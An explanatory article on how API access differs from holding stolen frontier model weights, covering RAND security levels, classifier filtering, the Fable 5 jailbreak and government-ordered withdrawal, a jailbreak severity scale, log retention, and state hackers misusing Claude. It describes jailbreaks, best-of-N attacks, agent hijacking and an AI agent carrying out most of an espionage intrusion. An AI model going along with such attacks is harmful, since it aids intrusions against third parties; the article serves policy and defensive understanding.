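# API access versus stolen model weights: what an attacker gains from use that cannot be logged or cut off

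## What is the difference between using a model through its provider and holding a copy of it?

Most people who use an AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude do not have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to the company that runs the model, called the provider, and the company's computers send back answers. This is called API access, after the application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another. The alternative is to hold a copy of the model and run it on one's own machines. Many developers publish their models for anyone to download. Developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models, mostly do not, so anyone who wants a private copy of one of those can get it only with the developer's agreement or by stealing it.

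A provider can read what a customer asks, change the model and close the account, but it can do none of this to a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. Governments and AI companies therefore worry about more than lost revenue when a frontier model is stolen. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal group could keep using the copy without the owner ever learning of it.

### Weights and requests

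A language model turns text into numbers and processes them through a long series of simple calculations. A typical step computes $f(Wx + b)$, which means multiplying a list of numbers $x$ by a large table $W$, adding a second list $b$, and applying a simple fixed function $f$. The entries of $W$ and $b$ across all the steps are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well, so they hold whatever the model has learned. The trained weights are stored as a file, which *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, puts in the terabytes for frontier models. A trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte.

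When a customer sends a question through an API, the provider's system first checks the key that identifies the account. Filters may then inspect the text, including classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that block requests they rate as harmful. The provider's chips split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run these through the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The customer receives only the text of the answer, which filters can also inspect, and the provider may store both sides of the exchange.

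Of these steps, only the arithmetic in the middle uses the weights, and that arithmetic is enough to produce an answer. The provider chooses to add the account check, the filters and the storage. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from Claude's developer, Anthropic, have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. Fable 5 has broader coverage by blocking classifiers, and Mythos 5 is available only to invited organisations. A thief who took the weights would have the model without the classifiers or the access limit. The stolen copy would still have the refusals that Anthropic trained into the weights, though further training can remove those too.

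RAND counted two prerequisites for running a model once somebody has its weights. One is the architecture, the plan of which table goes where in the chain. Many employees need to know this small amount of information, and RAND thought an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights. In practice, then, the main requirement is computing power, and running a model costs far less than training one. RAND cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimated the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words. Both figures are rough and now old, and a terabyte of weights needs a server with several data-centre chips. Even so, the weights contain the expensive part of the work, which is why developers guard them so closely.

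### Four ways to use a model

People ordinarily use a model through an account with its provider. A customer with secrets to protect, such as a bank or a ministry, may instead negotiate a licensed copy that runs on its own closed network. RAND treats this "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, as an environment with its own security needs. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Someone may also hold a covert copy, obtained without the owner's permission and used without the owner's knowledge.

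| Way of use | Who can see the use | Who can patch the model | Who can end the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the provider | The provider; how long it keeps records depends on its terms | The provider, without asking the customer | The provider, at any moment |
| Licensed copy on a closed network | The customer; the provider only as far as the contract and the network allow | The provider writes the new version, the customer installs it | The customer; the provider mainly through the contract |
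| Downloaded open-weight model | The holder | The holder; the developer can publish a new version but cannot replace old copies | The holder |
| Covert copy | The holder | The holder; the owner's patches never reach it | The holder, unless someone finds the machines |

If someone runs a private copy of a model on rented chips instead of their own, the cloud company can still switch the machines off.

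A downloaded open-weight model and a covert copy give their holder nearly the same control, since no one else can monitor how either is used or shut it off. A thief therefore gains only the capabilities that the stolen model has and the best free one lacks, and this advantage grows or shrinks as new open and closed models are released. The thief also takes on the expense and risk of the theft. A licensed copy offers much of the same privacy legally, but only to customers the provider is willing to supply.

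In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained illicit access to its models but did not take any weights. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform, obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. They had access to it for about two weeks, during which it ran without classifiers to block biological requests, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their use this way, because they would not have needed a key.

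### Intelligence services, criminals and RAND's scale

Attackers already misuse models through their providers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) collects such cases from December 2025 through August 2026, all involving the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The attackers who might prefer their own copy of a model fall into two broad groups, intelligence services and criminals, which differ greatly in the resources they could put into stealing one.

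Most people in the field now use vocabulary from RAND's 2024 work for this. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. For each class they defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a developer could expect to withstand those attacks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research ideas, reprints the definitions in full.

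| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operations | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
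| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Criminals reach OC3 at most on this scale. Intelligence services work at OC4, and at OC5 when a target matters enough to them. The classes describe operations rather than organisations. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers could each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a developer faces an OC5 operation therefore depends on how highly a state ranks that developer's model among the things it wants to steal.

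RAND's experts estimated that an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state has a more than 80 percent chance, according to RAND's press release (2024). The defences get stricter to match attackers' ability. At SL3, a developer lets staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and runs a programme against insider threats. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. SL5 requires storage on a completely isolated network, which RAND described in 2024 as "currently not possible" to achieve.

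These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them by trying to break through them. RAND offered them as guidelines, not as a compliance regime. Its experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, a developer could spend heavily on SL5 and still lose its weights to a determined state.

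### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. In the version carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said that it could not verify the report and that neither company immediately answered its request for comment. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how the two companies protect their systems, told the Financial Times that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, by Sehjal Gupta in the Hindustan Times, quotes her as adding that this is far below what defending against a state like China requires.

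Taken at face value, the rating means that the two companies can probably keep out criminal groups but probably not a leading intelligence service that makes a serious attempt. The word "probably" follows RAND's definition of SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers.

Anthropic had conceded much of this itself in the risk report it published on 14 August 2026. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the company described its protections as a defence against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not against sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher bar. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, and RAND's definition of OC3 gives a senior member of the research team as an example. A company that does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders is therefore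 arguably a little short of SL3, which is where the newspaper's sources put it. Anthropic uses its own safety scale, so the match is loose, but an admission against the company's interest deserves more weight than two anonymous sources.

Outsiders have a harder time telling how far short the protection of the weights falls. Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including limits on how much data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people approve access. It blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. The redaction is reasonable because publishing the caveats would help an attacker, but it means outsiders cannot check the claim.

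After the Financial Times story, Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments, as Gupta reports. OpenAI called the security of its models a priority and said it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic* on the Greek site Newsit. Rosen said stronger protection would include isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the weights. She also said these steps could slow the development of new models, which partly explains why the two competitors have not taken them all.

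Anthropic expects the pressure to steal model weights to increase. Providers are making API access safer by checking customers more strictly, keeping more records and making it harder to train rival models on their answers. As legitimate and semi-legitimate routes to unrestricted use become more difficult, stealing the weights may become more attractive by comparison.

### Known thefts

The public record of stolen weights is short. In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which was circulating online by early March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both files ended up in public, so the developers could see that they had lost control of them. In neither case did an attacker secretly keep a frontier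 model for private use.

The December rating estimates how well the defences would hold and is not a finding that anybody has stolen a model, as the Greek outlet newmoney notes in its summary of the *Financial Times* report. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 lists the unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights first in its proposed definition of a "Critical Safety Incident". Such a definition can only help with thefts that the developer notices.

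RAND observed that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A criminal group that had stolen a frontier model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom for it, and either would attract attention. An intelligence service would have strong reason to stay silent. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that no criminal group holds a stolen copy, and almost no evidence about states.

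## How can a provider patch, limit or cut off access?

A provider's options range from refusing a single request to withdrawing a model from every customer. The small measures run automatically, and a harmless user affected by one usually loses a single answer. People have to decide on the large measures, which can cut off millions of users who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 went through most of this range in June 2026.

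### Refusing or rerouting a request

Anthropic sorts the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers check into four classes. Ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems fall under "prohibited use", all of which the classifiers should block. "High-risk dual use" means work that security professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as breaking into a network or writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic blocks this too until it has better ways to tell who has permission. It allows many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, but still blocks a large fraction. "Benign" requests such as debugging should pass, and any block there is probably a mistake.

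Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless because its classifier makes errors in both directions. In simplified terms, the classifier scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks everything above a threshold. If the threshold sat exactly where real danger begins, a harmful request that scored slightly too low would get through. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower, so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. It calls the band of probably harmless requests above the threshold the "safety margin", and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, because a minor jailbreak may only get the user answers to requests within the margin, which were unlikely to do harm anyway.

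A classifier that blocks harmful requests also blocks some harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then stop about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even an accurate filter can inconvenience mostly innocent people. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

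A provider can send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable 5 hands such requests to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happens for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival on them. It chose to reroute most biology and chemistry requests, including those from ordinary researchers, because it wanted to release the model soon and had not yet built a narrower filter.

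### Usage limits and account bans

A rate limit caps how much a customer can use in a given period, whatever the content of the requests. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, for instance, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week and then had to buy credits. Anthropic had explained its staged launch by high demand and limited capacity, so such limits exist mostly for commercial reasons, and heavy legitimate users notice them first. These limits also slow down anyone who needs a very large number of answers, for example to distill the model.

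Banning an account takes longer because the provider needs evidence, usually a pattern across many requests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how such evidence can build up. From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse for "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden answers. OpenAI turned off its banning system so that the testers could keep working, and it strengthened the safeguards in response to more than a dozen detailed reports from them. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. UK AISI concluded that an ordinary malicious user would probably attract attention while developing one and eventually lose the account. Someone who got a finished attack from elsewhere would set off fewer flags.

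A ban cuts off one customer, or all the staff who share the account if the customer is a company. It does not stop the same people from signing up again, and organised abusers keep pools of replacement accounts. Governments can also ask for a ban. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that US officials asked Anthropic in the spring of 2026 to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said it complied quickly. Other press accounts named the company as South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

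### Bans by country and by owner

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its products in China. RTÉ reported that some users there still get access through VPN services, which make a connection appear to come from another country. Companies had the simpler option of signing up through a subsidiary incorporated abroad.

*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended Anthropic's sales ban to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a region Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. The ban includes firms more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Anthropic argued that the law in countries like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. Anthropic also feared that such customers would use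 distillation to advance their own models.

This ban applies based on ownership, regardless of conduct, so a subsidiary that used Claude for customer service loses access along with one that helped a military. The ban might affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among other firms, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss of revenue in the hundreds of millions and described the policy as the first of its kind publicly announced by a major US AI company. A provider can change its terms in a day, but enforcing them takes longer because it has to find out who owns each customer, and customers who expect a ban have reason to hide their ownership.

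### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations that defend important software. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a jailbreak bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests.

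Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic, but on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

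On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern Time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic kept them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model.

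The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export, a rule known as "deemed export". The order applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The only way to be sure of excluding foreigners was to cut off everyone, so by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline. Its other models kept running.

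The order about foreigners thus cut off Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned clients to consider more than the people who typed questions into Claude, because sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that called Fable 5 through the API could also stop working, even at a company with no foreign staff. The Glasswing members, who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws before attackers found them, lost access the same evening.

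The shutdown came about nine hours after the government's 90-minute ultimatum, but restoring the models took almost nineteen days. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 on 26 June for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

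### What the patch changed

The Amazon researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. During the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier to block this behaviour. It says that the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

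The tradeoff is that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Anthropic's figure covers one known technique and does not predict how well the classifier will do against the next one. An attacker can also keep trying. If 1 percent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a hundred attempts would give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). Those attempts would trigger an average of 99 blocks on one account, so the filter works much better when the provider also watches for repeated flags and bans the accounts behind them.

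Anthropic described the fix as a new classifier, which runs alongside the model and does not change its weights. Every customer got the fix at once, without installing anything.

### Did a narrow bypass justify a recall?

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Every provider's safeguards have narrow gaps, the company said, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

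Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day, and that AI models need to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the opposing account on X. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He thought a bypass that gave access to a cyberweapon was hard to call anything but serious, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.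 According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

Anthropic has the better evidence about what the Amazon researchers showed. It ran the tests itself, but it named the models, and Moussouris reached a similar view after reading the report. The Commerce Department published neither the order nor its reasons at the time. The government's case is stronger when it rests on the abilities the classifiers were meant to block. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. A partial bypass after two days is some evidence that a broader one could follow, as is UK AISI's early progress.

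According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls this standard unattainable in practice, and Anthropic also thinks that no provider can meet it today. The controls ended with a patch for one technique and a set of promises, so the government did not hold out for that standard.

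Tom's Hardware, citing Semafor, reports that the White House had another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this in the conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was right, it was a much better argument for a shutdown than the Amazon report. Otherwise, withdrawing both models from everyone looks out of proportion to a bypass that gave an attacker nothing new, though a short pause while both sides checked the report would have been easier to defend.

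### A severity score for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four points, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes it as a tool for discussions between companies and governments.

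| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The answers speed up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works across many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | A trusted tester found it after months and kept it secret | It is already public |

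The sum puts the jailbreak on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would have been. Reviewers can raise this rating but not lower it. They might raise it if the model has revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another.

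Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. An attacker who tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have gained a great deal. Getting the same answer from a model today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

By that rule, the Amazon technique would also score CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Officials could fairly object that Anthropic helped write the scale that would rate its own incident so low. But the principle is sound, because a bypass helps an attacker only to the extent that it lets them do something they couldn't already do. A weakness of the scale is that its four scores measure what a technique has done so far, and it leaves reviewers to judge whether a small bypass is the first step towards a large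 one.

Anthropic says that it will begin preliminary countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it confirms the severity, and that a team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### The provider's government

The Fable 5 case showed that the government can also cut off access to a model. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the likely legal basis as a 2018 export-control law that lets Commerce send such letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one to close a model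 to all foreigners everywhere.

Lawyers doubt that the law reaches this far. Export controls assume that something crosses a border, but Reddie points out that the weights of these models stay on servers in the United States and foreign customers receive only answers. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the letter controlled the models themselves, yet the department's export-control bureau has said that potential access alone to a controlled item does not count as releasing it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

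Anthropic complied within hours anyway. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and a company facing them can't easily wait for a court to decide who is right. On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department asking who in the administration decides when access returns and whether other developers would get similar letters (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments don't have to review such letters, as they do licence applications. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026).

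As conditions for ending the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Around the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needs its own AI. A foreign customer risks losing access with a few hours' notice or none, because of a dispute in which it has no part.

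### What a patch cannot undo

Providers can fix some flaws quickly once they know about them. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the flaws at once, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

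A similar case in 2026 took a little longer to fix. The security company Zenity found an attack, AgentForger, that let an outsider email instructions to a hidden agent and receive the results the same way. Townsend reported in SecurityWeek that the disclosure came on 4 June and the fix on 8 June.

In both cases friendly testers found the problem and reported it. An attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret, so it can stay open until the provider notices the misuse or someone else finds the same flaw. A patch prevents misuse only after it ships. Fable 5 was available with its original classifiers for more than three days, and anyone who had found the Amazon technique independently could have used it until the shutdown.

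The shutdown also could not take back answers that users had already received. If Fable 5 had given someone a list of flaws in a program, that person still had the list on 13 June, and it stayed useful until the program's owners fixed the flaws. Answers a rival has collected for distillation remain just as usable for training after a ban. Anthropic's requirement to keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days may help it find out who received what, but it doesn't let Anthropic delete their copies.

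## What do a provider's logs show, and who can read them?

Anthropic's 30-day record may help it trace dangerous answers, and it also covers customers who did nothing wrong. Most of them have little to fear from it, but a ministry or an arms manufacturer has more to fear, because the record shows what its staff are working on and Anthropic answers to a government that may be a rival. Exposure loss is the damage a user suffers when a provider or a government learns what the user was doing. A covert copy of the model would spare its holder both exposure loss and the risk of being cut off.

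### From single requests to a plan

The largest part of a log is the text of the prompts, any files the user uploads, and the answers. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it uses tools such as a browser or a command line, the log can also contain every command it issued and every result that came back, because the model has to read each result before choosing the next step. A customer who runs an agent on a computer network therefore sends the provider a description of that network. The log also includes the account's email address, the payment details, the internet address of each connection and the time of each request.

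These surrounding details can identify people who are trying to hide. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known phishing groups thought to serve Chinese intelligence. In at least one case, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the email address used to register the ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The operators of another set of accounts wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, inviting American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. Although they connected through VPNs that hid their location, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) placed them in mainland China because they wrote in the simplified characters used there and mostly worked during mainland business hours.

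Someone can learn more from the text of several requests by reading them together. Suppose one account sends the following five requests over a month.

| Request | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Summarise the annual report of a state-owned port | The target |
| Explain that country's limits on foreign ownership of harbours | The user wants to buy or lease it |
| Translate a dinner invitation to the deputy transport minister | The official the user hopes to win over |
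| Convert 340 million dollars into the local currency | The likely price |
| Find a hotel near the ministry for the second week of March | The date |

None of these five contains a secret, and there would be no reason for a filter to block any of them, but a rival bidder who read them all would know most of the plan.

Weak clues add up quickly. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to somebody planning such a bid, and each of five requests is ten times as common among bidders as among everyone else. If the requests were independent clues, together they would multiply the odds by $10^5$, from about 1 in 10,000 to about 10 to 1, a probability of roughly 91 percent. Real requests overlap, so the true gain would be smaller. The provider also has the text itself, and a person who reads it can see without statistics that somebody wants the port.

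### How long providers keep the record

Anthropic's retention periods depend on the kind of use and on whether its filters flag it. The table takes the periods for consumers from the November 2025 version of Anthropic's help page *How long do you store personal data*, and the rules for its most capable models from *Covered Models*, as they stood in late November 2026.

| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
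|---|---|
| Chats that the user deletes | Up to 30 days in its storage systems |
| Chats of users who allow training on them | Up to 5 years, in de-identified form |
| Chats that classifiers flag as violating the usage policy | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the classifier's scores |
| Chats on which the user has sent feedback | 5 years |
| Prompts and answers of covered models, such as Fable 5 | At least 30 days by default |

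All of these periods can be longer if the law requires it. Other American providers have similar rules. In 2025, OpenAI's developer terms let it keep abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, and Google's terms for the Gemini API set a period of 55 days.

Business customers with sensitive work have often negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after the reply. Anthropic withdrew this option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it launched them. It argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. The individual steps of an espionage or extortion campaign can also look like ordinary technical work. In its statement on the Fable 5 suspension,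 Anthropic repeated that it needed the records to research and mitigate jailbreaks, and conceded that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers".

Anthropic says that its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. Automated systems scan the conversations, and if they flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. Each time a reviewer does so, the access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. If the customer uses the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays with that cloud company.

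Customers complained anyway, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported Anthropic's promise that this would give customers the same privacy as zero retention. Despite the headline, the 30-day minimum was still the default in late November for every covered model, including the newest, Fable 5.2. Eligible customers could get zero retention for their own internal business applications for a limited time, but Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw it, so a foreign ministry could hardly rely on these terms for a secret programme.

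### What the logs have given away

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its coding tool Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. The group targeted roughly 30 of them, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

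Anthropic used the logs to reconstruct how the group worked. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Anthropic based this estimate on the volume and pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second, faster than people could have typed them. Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, so Anthropic concluded that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. In one example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

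Few intelligence services would want a foreign company to have such a detailed record of their targets and methods. Anthropic also noted evidence that the group gave other teams access to the breached systems after the first intrusions succeeded. Anthropic notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities, so the group may have lost some of that access too.

A Russian-speaking group revealed its interests in a similar way in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's planning and live operations. Many were Ukrainian or had ties to Ukraine, and drone makers appeared repeatedly. The group had spent several days taking apart the software of one drone's vision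 system. Anyone who reads this learns which Ukrainian technology Russian intelligence wants and which parts it probably does not yet understand.

In another case from the same report, the provider used its logs to identify two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group in Changsha as undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group also used Claude to look for flaws in a major security product and found several that were previously unknown. Such flaws are valuable to an attacker only while the product's maker is unaware of them, and by using Claude, the group revealed them to an American company that could warn the maker.

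### Office work as the weak point

The most revealing logs in OpenAI's reports came from requests for help with paperwork. In mid-October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

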